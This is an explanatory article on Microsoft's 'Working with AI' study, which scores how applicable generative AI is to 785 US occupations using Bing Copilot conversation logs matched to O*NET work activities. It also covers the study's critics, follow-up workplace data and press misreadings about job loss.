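# Microsoft's "Working with AI" study: measuring how applicable AI is to occupations from Copilot conversations

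## What did the study set out to measure, and from what data?

*Working with AI*, a Microsoft study by Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), examines what people use a generative AI chatbot for and which occupations do the same kinds of work. The researchers took about 200,000 conversations that people in the United States had with Microsoft's Bing Copilot between January and September 2024. They sorted the conversations by the kind of work involved, matched the results against a national database of what each occupation does, and gave each of 785 occupations an AI applicability score between 0 and 1. A high score means that people were already using Copilot, with reasonable success, for activities that make up much of that occupation's work. The score is for comparing occupations and doesn't measure hiring, pay or layoffs.

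The study set out to answer two questions: which work activities generative AI is useful for, and which occupations involve those activities. The conversations help answer only the first, because the researchers did not know any user's occupation. The link to occupations comes entirely from the database. The score for interpreters, for example, reflects users asking for help with things that interpreters also do, and would be the same even if no interpreter had ever used Copilot.

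### Authors and versions

The five authors, Kiran Tomlinson, Sonia Jaffe, Will Wang, Scott Counts and Siddharth Suri, all worked at Microsoft when they did the research. According to Microsoft Research's *Kiran Tomlinson* page, the first author is a senior researcher in its AI Interaction and Learning group, with a background in modeling how people choose and vote. Microsoft has an interest in the subject because it sells AI products, and the paper lists the authors' employment under competing interests. Only Microsoft could have supplied these data. The team has released its scores and the measurements behind them but keeps the conversations private for legal and privacy reasons. Outsiders can therefore rework how the activity measurements are turned into occupation scores, but they cannot check the labels against the conversations.

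Tomlinson and colleagues posted the first version of the paper on July 10, 2025, with the subtitle "Measuring the Occupational Implications of Generative AI". By the fifth version, posted on October 17, 2025, they had changed the subtitle to "Measuring the Applicability of Generative AI to Occupations". The later subtitle is a narrower claim and fits the data better, since researchers can see from conversation logs where people apply a tool but not what happens to their jobs afterwards. But in the October text they still explained a higher score as meaning that an occupation is "more likely to be impacted".

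The seventh and newest version of the paper dates from October 8, 2026 or later, because it cites a Bureau of Labor Statistics web page accessed that day. Every version analyzes data from the same nine months of 2024. The newest one includes the checklist that NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, requires with submissions, and it thanks anonymous reviewers, but the paper's acceptance there is unconfirmed.

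### Predicted and observed exposure

Economists were studying which jobs a new technology would affect long before chatbots existed. Their usual method, which Tomlinson and colleagues trace to a 2003 paper by Autor, Levy and Murnane, is to break an occupation into tasks, estimate how much of each task the technology can do, and add up the estimates. When the technology is AI, researchers call the result AI exposure, a term for any measure of how much an occupation's work overlaps with what AI can do or what people use it for.

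Most of the difficulty lies in the middle step. Until recently, the estimates were predictions. The best-known example for language models is *GPTs are GPTs* (2024), by Eloundou, Manning, Mishkin and Rock. Human annotators and a language model judged whether access to a language model would cut the time an occupational task takes by at least half. From these judgments, the researchers predicted that 80% of American workers could have at least a tenth of their tasks affected, and that 19% could have half affected.

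The one large advantage of prediction is that it can cover every task, since an annotator can rate even those nobody has tried to do with AI. But the rating is an opinion about a tool, often from someone who has never done the job, and people may not use the tool as the annotator imagines.

The newer approach is to study how people use AI. The study most similar to Microsoft's is *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (2025), in which Handa, Tamkin and colleagues at Anthropic sorted millions of conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude, by occupational task. OpenAI researchers have since published a similar study of ChatGPT, and Google researchers one of Gemini. Usage is better evidence than a forecast in one respect, because it shows that somebody thought the tool worth trying. Tomlinson and colleagues add that heavy use is some evidence of success, since people are unlikely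 to keep using a chatbot for something it does badly.

Usage logs alone can't show why an activity hardly appears in them. AI may be bad at it, or the people who use that particular product may not do it or may not have thought of asking for help with it. This is a good reason to keep both kinds of measure, and the Microsoft team takes roughly this position. It notes how widely researchers and policymakers rely on the Eloundou scores and offers its own as a "real-world complement" to them. The two sets of scores agree fairly well, though not on everything.

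### The conversations

Bing Copilot, now Microsoft Copilot, was a free public chatbot. It is a different product from Microsoft 365 Copilot, which companies buy for their staff. The researchers kept only conversations from the United States because the occupational database describes American jobs. Software removed personally identifying details from the text.

The researchers drew two samples of about 100,000 conversations each. For the first, the uniform sample, every US conversation between January 1 and September 30, 2024, had an equal chance of selection. This sample fairly represents what people did with Copilot in that period, and most of the study's results come from it. Because the researchers sampled conversations rather than people, someone who used Copilot every day was much more likely to appear in it than someone who tried it once.

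The second sample contains only conversations in which the user clicked a thumbs-up or thumbs-down icon on at least one of the chatbot's answers. Those clicks are the only direct record of whether users were satisfied, but they are skewed. Some people rate answers far more readily than others, some kinds of request draw ratings more often, and the users who bring one kind of task may be harsher critics. Activity counts from this sample would partly reflect who tends to leave ratings, so Tomlinson and colleagues instead use it to see which activities earned the best ratings and to check a language model's judgments of whether Copilot had completed what the user asked for.

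The uniform sample may not represent generative AI use in general, because it covers one product and different chatbots attract different work. Claude's users lean toward coding and mathematics and ChatGPT's toward writing, while Copilot's users brought far fewer computing and mathematical tasks than Claude's. "Working with AI" lists the age of its data first among its limitations. Models have improved dramatically since 2024, and people now also use them as agents, which carry out long tasks with software tools. Low use of Copilot for an activity in 2024 is therefore weak evidence about what AI can do for that activity today.

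### How O\*NET describes work

"Working with AI" links conversations to occupations by describing both in terms from O\*NET 29.0, a database of occupations that the US Department of Labor sponsors. O\*NET describes work at four levels of detail. The most detailed level has 18,796 tasks, each specific to one occupation. The next three levels are progressively broader, with about 2,000 detailed work activities, 332 intermediate ones and 41 generalized ones.

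The paper follows one task of economists up through these levels:

| Level | Example |
|---|---|
| Task | Compiling and analyzing data to explain the economy and forecast market trends |
| Detailed work activity | Forecast economic, political, or social trends |
| Intermediate work activity | Analyze market or industry conditions |
| Generalized work activity | Analyzing data or information |

A task can belong to several detailed activities, and a detailed activity includes tasks from many occupations. Above that, the structure is a strict tree, in which each detailed activity belongs to exactly one intermediate activity and each intermediate activity to exactly one generalized activity. At the third level, 29 occupations analyze market or industry conditions, including economists, marketing managers, credit analysts and political scientists.

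Tomlinson and colleagues work at this third level, and "work activity" from here on means one of the 332 intermediate activities. This is the main difference from the Anthropic study, which sorted conversations by task. For example, a user might ask for help with a short program. Data scientists, web developers, database architects and some 30 other occupations each have their own programming tasks in O\*NET, and the conversation may not reveal which of these occupations the user has, if any. Handa and colleagues assigned each conversation a single task, and with it a single occupation, so only one of these occupations is credited. In the Microsoft study, the only matching activity is "Program computer systems or production equipment", and the conversation counts as evidence for every occupation that performs it.

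The shorter list also allowed a more thorough search. To find one task among nearly 19,000, Handa and colleagues had to narrow the options in stages, from broad categories to specific ones. The Microsoft team had a language model consider all 332 activities for every conversation and answer yes or no to each. A conversation can therefore have several labels, or none if it involves no work activity. This suits how people use chatbots, since a request to research a topic and write it up involves at least two kinds of work.

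Broad activities put easy and difficult work under the same heading. In O\*NET's terms, a user who asks what a mitochondrion is and a biologist who plans a year of experiments are both researching biological phenomena. Sharing the credit among occupations carries the same risk, because Copilot may be able to help with a beginner's script but not to design a bank's database. The researchers were aware of the problem and had the model rate, for each match, how much of the whole activity Copilot had shown it could handle. They built that rating into the score, along with a measure of whether Copilot completed the task. They say the Anthropic study included neither measure.

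The team took wages and the number of workers in each occupation from the Bureau of Labor Statistics. It excluded some occupations for lack of data, including all military ones. The remaining 785 occupations accounted for 149.8 million of the 151.9 million people in the Bureau's 2023 employment figures.

### User goals and AI actions

"Working with AI" also differs from the Anthropic study in giving each conversation two separate sets of labels. The user goal is the work activity the person is trying to accomplish with the AI's help, and the AI action is the work activity the AI itself performs. For example, if someone can't get a document to print and asks Copilot how to do it, the user goal is to operate office equipment. Copilot explains how, so the AI action is training others to use equipment.

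The user's goal and Copilot's action can be the same. If a user asks for a spell-check of a research paper and Copilot corrects a few words, both count as editing written materials. In its instructions to the language model, the team uses this example to explain that correcting a paper's spelling does not count as the AI writing a research paper, even if the user ultimately wants to write one.

Tomlinson and colleagues separate user goals from AI actions because the two can point to different occupations. When someone uses Copilot to look into a subject, the user is gathering information, as journalists and scientists do, while Copilot is providing it, as librarians, receptionists and customer service agents do. They describe the AI action as work that a third party might otherwise have done. A single label would tie the conversation to only one of these groups, so the study counts it for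 both. Each occupation gets one score from user goals and another from AI actions, and the study averages the two.

The labels for user goals and AI actions differ a good deal. According to the October 2025 version, they had no activity in common in 40% of conversations. Buying goods or services made up a share of user goals 118 times as large as its share of AI actions, which makes sense because the chatbot could advise on a purchase but seldom make one. Training others to use equipment was 16 times as common among AI actions as among user goals.

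Averaging the user-goal and AI-action scores can hide large gaps between them. Fast food cooks rank higher than about 83% of occupations on user goals but higher than only 6% on AI actions, because many people asked Copilot for help with preparing food, while Copilot did not prepare food itself. Many of those people were presumably cooking at home. The study still counts their questions toward the work of professional cooks, because O\*NET defines an activity by what someone does, and the logs do not show whether anyone was being paid.

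## How does a conversation become a score for an occupation?

### Labeling the conversations

Tomlinson and colleagues gave each full conversation to GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model from 2024. They asked it to summarize the user goal and the AI action, each in the style of an O\*NET work activity such as "Resolve computer problems", and to reword each summary four times.

The team used these summaries to rank O\*NET's 332 activities by similarity in meaning, because O\*NET may have no activity with the same wording to use as a label. An embedding model, which turns texts into numbers so that similar meanings get similar numbers, compared all five phrasings with each activity. Averaging over the five reduced the effect of word choice. Each conversation then had two rankings of the full list, one for the user goal and one for the AI action.

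GPT-4o worked through each ranking in blocks of 20 activities, answering yes or no for each one, which took 17 prompts per ranking. Before each answer, it had to write one sentence on what the activity means in O\*NET and another on whether the conversation fits. The team chose blocks of 20 because larger blocks made the answers less accurate. It also found that grouping similar activities together made the answers more reliable.

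On average, a conversation matched about three user goals and six AI actions. To calculate activity shares, the team splits each conversation equally, so if it has three user goals, each counts as a third of a conversation.

### How reliable are the labels?

Three of the authors checked the labels by hand on 195 English conversations, because the conversations were too sensitive to show to outsiders. For each conversation, each of them saw 20 candidate user goals and 20 candidate AI actions and independently listed the ones that applied. The team used 95 of the conversations to improve its prompts and kept the other 100 for the final test.

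The percentage of answers on which two raters agree would be misleading here, because most activities have nothing to do with any given conversation. Two raters who each said yes to a random 5% of activities would still agree about 90% of the time, almost always because both said no. The team therefore used Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

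A kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce, and 1 means perfect agreement. Kappa averaged about 0.51 between pairs of human annotators and about 0.40 between GPT-4o and the humans. If every rater said yes to 5% of activities, these averages would mean that when one human said yes, another human would also say yes a little over half the time, and GPT-4o would do so about 43% of the time.

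Tomlinson and colleagues attribute the low figures to the difficulty of the question, because there is often a good case both that an activity applies to a conversation and that it doesn't. The results fit that explanation. Agreement between humans was well below perfect, and replacing one human with the model lowered it by a much smaller amount. But the test was also fairly lenient. The annotators had designed the study, so they probably shared more assumptions than outsiders would. All the candidates also came from the 100 activities most similar to the summary, so the test could not detect mistakes among the other 232.

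### Do the labels favor generic activities?

Random labeling mistakes would mostly cancel out over 100,000 conversations, but a consistent bias would not. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) argue that labels based on chat logs have such a bias because classifiers assign too many chats to generic activities that span many occupations.

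The problem, according to Bick and colleagues, is that an O\*NET activity combines what a person does with the purpose of doing it, and a chat often shows only what the person does. Suppose an economics professor asks a chatbot to help analyze data for a research project. The matching O\*NET activity is researching topics in an area of expertise. A classifier that doesn't know the user's job may instead choose analyzing data to identify trends, which O\*NET does not list for economics professors. In the ChatGPT data, they note, more than 15% of chats are labeled as editing written materials, although only 2.4% of workers are in occupations for which O\*NET lists that activity. Most people who edit at work do it as part of another activity, such as preparing a report or a legal document.

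For comparison, the researchers used a survey that starts from the worker's occupation. The Real-Time Population Survey is conducted online among Americans aged 18 to 64, with about 5,000 respondents in each round. In four rounds between August 2025 and May 2026, workers gave their job title and saw the ten most important detailed activities that O\*NET lists for it. They marked the ones they did, then the ones for which they regularly used generative AI. From these answers, the researchers calculated how AI use at work is divided among the same 332 activities that Microsoft used.

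The survey results are very different from the user goals in Microsoft's Copilot data. The correlation between the two sets of activity shares is only 0.10, or 0.35 when comparing only their rank order. The ten most common activities make up 60.8% of use in the Copilot data but 22.2% in the survey, and the largest activity makes up 23.2% compared with 4.1%.

Generic labels are probably not the only reason. The Copilot conversations date from 2024 and include people's private use, while the survey covers use at work one to two years later. The survey also leaves out anything beyond a worker's top ten activities and any AI use the worker didn't notice. Still, the ranking of activities in the Copilot data is much closer to the rankings in the ChatGPT and Claude data (rank correlations of 0.69 and 0.62) than to the survey's. This is consistent with a bias shared by classifiers of chat logs, although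 the logs may have other things in common.

Tomlinson and colleagues use shared activities because they don't know users' occupations, and guessing them would introduce errors. They point out that someone asking for a recipe is probably cooking at home, but always making the most likely guess could lead them to conclude that AI has no bearing on chefs' work. They want to find activities that AI can help with, so it doesn't matter much that most people who ask for editing help aren't editors.

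The concentration of the Copilot data also affects the scores less than the low correlations suggest. An activity counts as covered once it reaches 0.05% of conversations, so one with 20% is no more covered than one with 0.06%. The objection remains serious for specialized activities, which may fall below 0.05% because their conversations were labeled as generic activities instead. Allowing several labels should help, since a conversation can then get both a specialized and a generic label, but nobody has measured by how much.

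The objection is strongest when the scores are used to estimate who uses AI. Bick and colleagues say measures of occupational exposure built from chat labels are "likely inaccurate" and recommend their survey measure instead. Customer service representatives have one of the highest scores in the Microsoft study, yet only 30% of them reported using generative AI for work, compared with 45% of all workers in May 2026. Public relations specialists score lower, but 80% of them reported using it.

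### Completion and scope

The score also depends on two measures of how much the AI helped. One, the completion rate, comes from GPT-4o-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, which classified each conversation by whether the AI had completed the user's task, made some progress or made no real progress. That rating applies to every activity in the conversation, so if Copilot wrote a good letter but got a calculation wrong, both activities would get the same rating.

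The team compared these verdicts with users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In an earlier version of the paper, the correlation was only 0.28 for individual conversations, but when conversations were grouped by activity, it was 0.83 for user goals and 0.76 for AI actions. So the model's verdicts poorly predict whether a particular user was satisfied, but predict fairly well which activities tend to satisfy users. Neither the verdicts nor the ratings can show whether an answer proved sound when the user later relied on it.

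GPT-4o rated scope when it assigned the labels. For each match, it estimated how much of the activity's work, across all occupations, the AI could do using only the ability seen in that conversation. The options were none, minimal, limited, moderate, significant and complete, and the scope share is the proportion of matches rated moderate or higher. This estimate is partly hypothetical and hard for anyone to make, and agreement in the human check was weaker on scope than on the labels.

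### The formula

The study calculates a user-goal score for each occupation by adding up, over all its activities:

weight in the occupation × (1 if the activity share is at least 0.05%, otherwise 0) × completion rate × scope share

It does the same with AI actions, and the AI applicability score is the average of the two results.

The weights estimate how much of the job each activity makes up. They come from O\*NET surveys in which workers said whether a task was relevant to their job and, if so, rated its importance from 1 to 5. A task's weight is 2 to the power of its average importance, multiplied by the share of workers who called it relevant. Each extra point of importance doubles the weight. A task with importance 4 that 90% of workers call relevant gets 16 × 0.9 = 14.4, while one with importance 3 and 60% relevance gets 8 × 0.6 = 4.8. The team adds up the weights of the tasks under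 each activity and scales the totals so that each occupation's weights sum to 1. Importance is only a stand-in for time, since a vital task may take just five minutes a week.

Here is an invented example, for a museum attendant with three activities:

| Activity | Weight | Activity share | Completion rate | Scope share | Adds to user-goal score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helping visitors | 0.5 | 0.4% | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.27 |
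| Writing notices | 0.3 | 0.06% | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.096 |
| Inspecting displays | 0.2 | 0.01% | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0 |

The user-goal score is 0.27 + 0.096 + 0 = 0.366. Inspecting displays has the highest completion rate but adds nothing, because too few people asked about it. It would have added 0.095 if its activity share had been 0.05%.

Suppose that all the measures are the same for AI actions, but that half the weight of helping visitors comes from physical tasks, such as pushing wheelchairs. In the newest version of the study, that half counts as zero in the AI-action score, because a chatbot can't push a wheelchair. Helping visitors then adds 0.25 × 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.135, and the AI-action score is 0.135 + 0.096 = 0.231. The AI applicability score is the average of 0.366 and 0.231, or about 0.30.

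Most of the variation in scores between occupations comes from coverage. Across the 22 major occupation groups, average coverage runs from 0.11 in farming, fishing and forestry to 0.64 in computer and mathematical work. Average completion stays between 0.80 and 0.94, and average scope between 0.38 and 0.51. Completion is highest in building and grounds cleaning, one of the lowest-scoring groups. People's questions about this work mostly got satisfactory answers, but there were too few of them for much of the job to count as covered.

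### Why only comparisons are meaningful

An activity share of 0.05% is equivalent to about 50 whole conversations in the uniform sample of roughly 100,000. With that as the threshold, 127 of the 332 activities count as covered for user goals and 87 for AI actions. Tomlinson and colleagues chose it because it nearly minimizes the number of occupations with user-goal coverage of exactly 0 or 1, which makes it good for telling occupations apart. Neither this threshold nor any other marks the point at which AI becomes useful for an activity.

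The choice of threshold greatly affects any claim about how much work AI can do. Almost no workers have half of their work covered at a threshold of 1%, but almost all do at 0.01%. The Anthropic study's well-known finding that people used Claude for at least a quarter of the tasks in 36% of occupations also depends on the threshold. Tomlinson and colleagues point out that it uses a threshold of about 0.0015% of conversations, roughly one-thirtieth of theirs.

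The order of occupations is much more stable than the scores themselves. The team recalculated the scores with thresholds ranging from very low to a thousand times higher, and the results all correlated strongly with the published scores. Readers can therefore reasonably conclude that AI was more applicable to an occupation scoring 0.4 than to one scoring 0.2, but not that AI can do 40% of the first job.

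Even the ranking of occupations has a weakness, because the threshold can lower the scores of unusual jobs. If few people do an activity, few will ask a chatbot about it, however well the chatbot could help. An earlier version of "Working with AI" gives this as the reason some small, specialized occupations score surprisingly low.

### The adjustment for physical tasks

The first version of the study did not adjust for physical tasks, and some of its scores were hard to believe. Passenger attendants, who look after travelers on trains, buses and ships, had the third-highest score, 0.47. Much of their work falls under broad activities such as providing general assistance to others, which Copilot also did constantly. Tomlinson and colleagues acknowledged that "providing general assistance" means something different for an attendant than for a chatbot.

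In the newest version, passenger attendants score 0.376 and rank twelfth. Their coverage, completion and scope figures barely changed, so the drop comes from the adjustment. Because the adjustment applies only to AI actions, which make up half of the final score, their AI-action score must have fallen by about 0.19.

| Occupation | First version | Newest version |
|---|---|---|
| Interpreters and translators | 0.49 | 0.492 |
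| Passenger attendants | 0.47 | 0.376 |
| Customer service representatives | 0.44 | 0.408 |
| Telephone operators | 0.42 | 0.342 |

Ticket agents and travel clerks (0.41 in the first version) and hosts and hostesses (0.37) have dropped out of the top 40. Other scores hardly changed. Writers and authors went from 0.45 to 0.454, and telemarketers from 0.40 to 0.404. The average for food preparation and serving, a group with 13 million workers, went from 0.18 to 0.17.

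The adjustment removes physical work from the AI-action score but does not account for other differences between what a chatbot and a worker do under the same heading. For example, an attendant who calms a frightened passenger during an emergency is not doing physical work, but O\*NET may describe the task in words that also fit a chatbot answering a question about train times.

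## What did the study find, and why did translators and writers score so high?

### What people wanted and what Copilot did well

People used Copilot mostly to find information, write and communicate with others. Copilot mostly gave them information, wrote for them, taught and advised. For example, researching healthcare issues was 20.5 times as common among user goals as among AI actions, while training others on health or medical topics was 11.2 times as common among AI actions as among user goals. Similarly, performing athletic activities was far more common among user goals, and coaching was far more common among AI actions.

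Writing was among the most successful uses of Copilot. Tomlinson and colleagues ranked the common activities by users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the top of the list included writing and editing, evaluating or buying things, and researching health, law and culture. Writing also scored well when GPT-4o-mini judged whether Copilot had completed the task, as did explaining, advising and training. Visual design and data analysis did badly on both measures and made up ten of the fifteen activities with the worst user ratings. These results come from a free chatbot in 2024, so they are poor evidence about current tools.

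Writers and translators score so high mainly because their jobs consist largely of writing, research and explaining. People asked Copilot about most of the activities in such jobs often enough for them to count as covered, and Copilot usually completed what they asked for. Both of these raise an occupation's score.

### The highest and lowest scores

| Occupation | AI applicability score | US workers, 2023 |
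|---|---|---|
| Interpreters and translators | 0.492 | 51,560 |
| Historians | 0.462 | 3,040 |
| Writers and authors | 0.454 | 49,000 |
| Sales representatives of services | 0.449 | 1.14 million |
| Computer numerically controlled tool programmers | 0.419 | 28,000 |
| Broadcast announcers and radio disc jockeys | 0.409 | 25,000 |
| Customer service representatives | 0.408 | 2.86 million |
| Telemarketers | 0.404 | 82,000 |
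| Political scientists | 0.391 | 5,600 |
| Mathematicians | 0.386 | 2,200 |

These occupations differ greatly in size, with about 55 customer service representatives for every interpreter or translator. Those two occupations and sales representatives of services make up about 94% of the workers in the top ten.

The tool programmers are a surprising entry because they write instructions for machines that cut metal and other materials. O\*NET groups all programming under a single activity, so Copilot requests for help with ordinary software also raised the score of this factory occupation.

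Among the 22 major groups, computer and mathematical work and sales have the highest employment-weighted averages, both 0.29. Office and administrative support follows at 0.26, then community and social service at 0.25. The lowest are healthcare support (0.05), farming, fishing and forestry (0.06) and construction and extraction (0.07).

Some white-collar work scores low. Management and legal occupations both average 0.13, less than food preparation and serving, and legal support workers, such as paralegals, average 0.06. Copilot completed the user's task about as often in the activities of legal occupations as in those of sales occupations, but coverage was 0.33 in legal work, compared with 0.56 in sales. Legal coverage was probably lower because few people brought specialized legal work to a free public chatbot.

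Several occupations score zero, including orderlies, pile driver operators and the 120,710 people who run water and wastewater treatment plants. Roofers score 0.009, and the country's 836,230 maids and housekeeping cleaners score 0.008. A zero means none of the occupation's activities reached 0.05% of conversations, not that Copilot failed at them. The completion rate for the water plant operators' activities was 0.92, higher than the rate for the interpreters'.

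### Why interpreters and translators come first

Interpreters and translators have coverage of 0.98, a completion rate of 0.883 and a scope share of 0.568. Multiplying the three gives the published score of 0.492. For most occupations this multiplication is only approximate, because the rates vary between activities. The occupation ranks first because its coverage is nearly total. Of the three factors, its limited scope lowers the score the most.

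Coverage of 0.98 means that activities making up 98% of the job's weight each accounted for at least 0.05% of conversations, not that AI can do 98% of the job. Both the activities and the occupation are broad. The occupation combines people who interpret live speech or sign language with people who translate written texts. Both kinds of work fit O\*NET's description "Translate information for others", so asking a chatbot to translate a menu counts toward coverage of a court interpreter's work.

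Live interpreting is also more important to the occupation than written translation, according to the importance ratings on O\*NET OnLine's *Interpreters and Translators* page. It scores 93 out of 100, while reading written materials and rewriting them in another language scores 68. The gap equals one point on the study's 1-to-5 scale, which would give live interpreting about twice the weight of written translation before the adjustment for relevance. The highest-rated task, at 97, is following ethical codes on confidentiality.

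The study's adjustment for physical tasks barely changes the score for interpreters and translators, because interpreting is seldom physical work, even in a hospital room or a courtroom. But 80% of those surveyed for O\*NET have face-to-face discussions every day. The formula doesn't account for how serious a mistake would be, though 51% said that one they couldn't readily correct would usually be extremely serious.

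Writers and authors have lower coverage (0.850) and completion (0.841) than interpreters and translators but a higher scope share (0.603). The higher scope share means that in conversations involving their activities, Copilot more often showed it could handle a substantial part of the activity. None of these measures shows whether the writing was good enough to publish.

### How graphic designers fell to the middle

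Ranking occupations by coverage alone would put about 94% of all pairs of occupations in the same order as the full score does. But completion and scope greatly change the rank of a few occupations. Graphic designers, craft artists, mechanical drafters, and special effects artists and animators are in the top 3% on coverage alone but near the middle on the full score. People often asked Copilot for visual design, but it often failed to complete the task.

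Occupations that rely on conversation and persuasion rank higher on the full score than on coverage alone. Telemarketers rise from 69th to 8th, customer service representatives from 35th to 7th, and public relations specialists from 100th to 18th.

Graphic designers' ranking is probably one of the study's results least likely to last. Tomlinson and colleagues point out that newer tools may do better at visual design. If completion and scope for design work rose to the levels Copilot achieved in writing, designers would move back toward the top, even if people asked for such work no more often.

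### Assistance and delegation

Fast food cooks rank much higher on user goals than on AI actions. Exercise trainers and group fitness instructors show the opposite pattern, ranking higher than only 17% of occupations on user goals but higher than 75% on AI actions. Training and development managers, coaches and choreographers show a similar gap, because so much of what Copilot did was teaching and coaching.

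Tomlinson and colleagues infer that workers in occupations with a high user-goal score may keep doing the same tasks with AI's help. Workers in occupations with a high AI-action score may instead delegate tasks to AI and concentrate on the rest of the job. By this reasoning, delegation is more likely in media and financial occupations, and assistance is more likely in food preparation.

The gaps in the scores are real, but the inference that trainers delegate work to Copilot is weaker. Many of the people Copilot coached presumably wanted advice on their own exercise, and few were likely to be trainers handing over part of their work. If so, the trainers' high AI-action score reflects Copilot doing for the public what a trainer might otherwise do, which could affect even trainers who never use a chatbot.

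### Comparison with predictions and wages

The scores mostly agree with the predictions that Eloundou and colleagues made before such usage data existed. The employment-weighted correlation is 0.73 across individual occupations. It was 0.91 across major occupation groups in an earlier version of the study, so the two methods agree more about broad kinds of work than about individual occupations. The methods are not fully independent, since both rely on O\*NET's descriptions of the work in each occupation.

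Earlier research found that better-paid occupations were considerably more exposed to AI, but Tomlinson and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.13 between wages and applicability when occupations are weighted by employment. Without the weighting, the correlation is 0.17 for user goals and 0.32 for AI actions.

Weighting matters because occupational categories are partly arbitrary. Official statistics divide cooks into several occupations, including fast food, restaurant and short-order cooks, but put maids and housekeeping cleaners in one. An unweighted correlation counts every category once, so 3,040 historians count as much as 2.86 million customer service representatives. Weighting by employment gives each worker equal influence. The correlation then falls, mainly because sales and office support jobs have high scores and employ many people at relatively low wages.

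The weighted figure is better for questions about the workforce, but a few very large occupations, and any errors in their scores, can dominate it. With or without weighting, the data give little support to the idea that AI is relevant only to well-paid professionals. Scores also vary widely among occupations with the same educational requirements.

### What changed during 2024

Copilot's uses became more varied over the nine months. Measured as the number of equally common activities that would give the same spread of conversations, variety rose by about 40% for both user goals and AI actions. The average applicability score rose too, especially for user goals. Most of the increase came from coverage, as more activities crossed the 0.05% threshold. Completion rose a little, and scope hardly changed.

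In *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) tested whether people were learning to do more with the chatbot by following 11,905 Bing Copilot users between April and September 2024. They left out anyone who had used it in the previous three months, so that most of the sample would be new users. They divided each person's active days into quarters and counted the different kinds of request and subjects in each.

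Between the first and last quarters, the variety of each user's requests and subjects fell by roughly 10% to 30%, among light and heavy users alike. Meanwhile, across all users, simple factual lookups fell from 62.4% to 49.2% of conversations, while text generation rose from 6.1% to 11.6%. Overall use changed because people who started later used Copilot differently from those who had started earlier. Heavy users also differed from light users from their first days, making more professional and creative requests. The rise in applicability scores during 2024 may therefore be due more to who was using Copilot than to any change in what it could do.

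Hicke and Tomlinson also found that their classifier's verdicts on whether a task was completed often differed from people's. The classifier used the same model as the main study and a similar prompt. In a sample of public chatbot conversations chosen to include equal numbers of each verdict, two human annotators agreed with each other 62% of the time and with the model only 52% and 39% of the time. Many conversations the model marked incomplete contained nothing to complete, such as a user who typed only "Hi". Hicke and Tomlinson therefore treat completion as partly a measure of how concrete a request is. Empty conversations should distort the applicability scores less, because they shouldn't match any work activity.

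### Workplace use in 2026

The 2024 data mix work and personal use, and they are now old. *AI in the Enterprise* (Counts, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applied nearly the same method to Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, the company's workplace product. All five researchers from the original study took part, so this is a follow-up and not an independent check.

For the main analysis of work activities, the team sampled 105,000 conversations from organizations around the world in February 2026. It excluded educational institutions and data stored separately under EU rules. The researchers estimate that 82% to 89% of the product's use is for work. A newer model, GPT-4.1-mini, labeled each conversation from a list of the 20 most likely activities instead of all 332.

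Writing was even more prominent than in the consumer data. Editing written materials made up 22% of user goals and 16% of AI actions, and no other user goal exceeded about 3%. Providing information to guests, clients or customers, a familiar role for Copilot, ranked second among AI actions at 9%.

The dominance of editing is relevant to Bick and colleagues' argument that chat labels favor generic activities. Private use could explain some of the concentration in the 2024 data, but it can't explain much of the concentration in the workplace data. Across the activities in the workplace data, share of user goals was almost uncorrelated with share of work in the labor market (−0.01). Counts and colleagues likewise presume that people edit as part of many other jobs.

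Unlike in the original study, the team could group users by job title. They used these groups to analyze requests, though the applicability scores still come from O\*NET. Programming accounted for 20% of requests from people in software and IT but only 4% from people in content creation and journalism. The second group used Copilot more for research and editing than for writing new text: 34% of their requests were for information, 31% for improvements to existing text, and only 11% for new content.

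In a separate sample of more than five million prompts, requests for information fell from 38% to 33% of the total between June and September 2025, while requests to refine text rose from under 22% to 28.5%. Counts and colleagues interpret this as a move away from using chat as a search engine, though they caution that the period was short. Because these figures are shares, the number of information requests may still have grown. The team also did not follow individual users, so the shift may have come from new users with different habits, as a similar one did in 2024.

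Activities absent from the conversations made up an estimated 37% of the work done in banking, 47% in consulting and 57% in manufacturing. Counts and colleagues describe such gaps as possible areas of growth for AI. Microsoft, which sells Copilot, has a commercial interest in seeing them that way. Some of the missing work, such as assembling products, may not suit a chatbot.

The broad pattern of applicability stayed the same. Computer and mathematical occupations again came first, at 0.64, and the office support group and the arts and media group both scored 0.55. Groups that mostly do information work scored at least 0.40, while those that mostly do physical work scored 0.25 or less.

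Scores were about twice as high as in 2024. Wider coverage can't explain the whole increase, because with 2024 levels of completion and scope, computer and mathematical occupations would have scored only about 0.45 even if all their activities had been covered. Either Copilot completed more tasks and handled larger parts of each activity, or the newer model gave similar work higher ratings. The change of product may also have contributed, since people at work probably bring more clearly defined tasks than people trying out a free chatbot.

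## Does a high score mean that jobs will be lost?

A high score does not mean that jobs will be lost. The researchers used no hiring or layoff data to calculate the scores, and employment has risen in some high-scoring occupations and fallen in others. Between 2019 and 2024, the number of telemarketers in the United States halved while the number of management analysts grew by a quarter, and both were among the study's 40 top-scoring occupations. The idea that the scores predict job losses spread through press coverage of the study's first version in July 2025.

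### How the ranking became a list of threatened jobs

The study's first version listed the 40 occupations with the highest scores and the 40 with the lowest, and reporters based their stories on these lists. Windows Central's *AI threatens to eliminate 40 job roles* (2025) began with "It's RIP for journalists" and described the low-scoring jobs as the "least at risk". Gizmodo's *What Jobs Will AI Replace?* divided the occupations into those "vulnerable to AI takeover" and those "safe from AI", although it also quoted the researchers' warning against this conclusion. Fortune's *Microsoft researchers have revealed the 40 jobs most exposed to AI* (Fore, 2026; first published July 31, 2025) reported that the list of high-scoring jobs went viral and that professionals called those jobs "most at risk".

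The researchers didn't know any user's profession, so the ranking can't reflect how often people in each profession used AI, although Windows Central told readers that it did.

Kiran Tomlinson, the first author, told reporters in a statement that the score shows where AI could change how people work, not which jobs it will "take away or replace". Tomlinson added that the research did not suggest AI could do all the work of any occupation. On August 21, 2025, the researchers published a longer clarification, Microsoft's *Applicability vs. job displacement*. They wrote that the study draws no conclusions about jobs being eliminated and that its method is unlikely to support firm conclusions about this.

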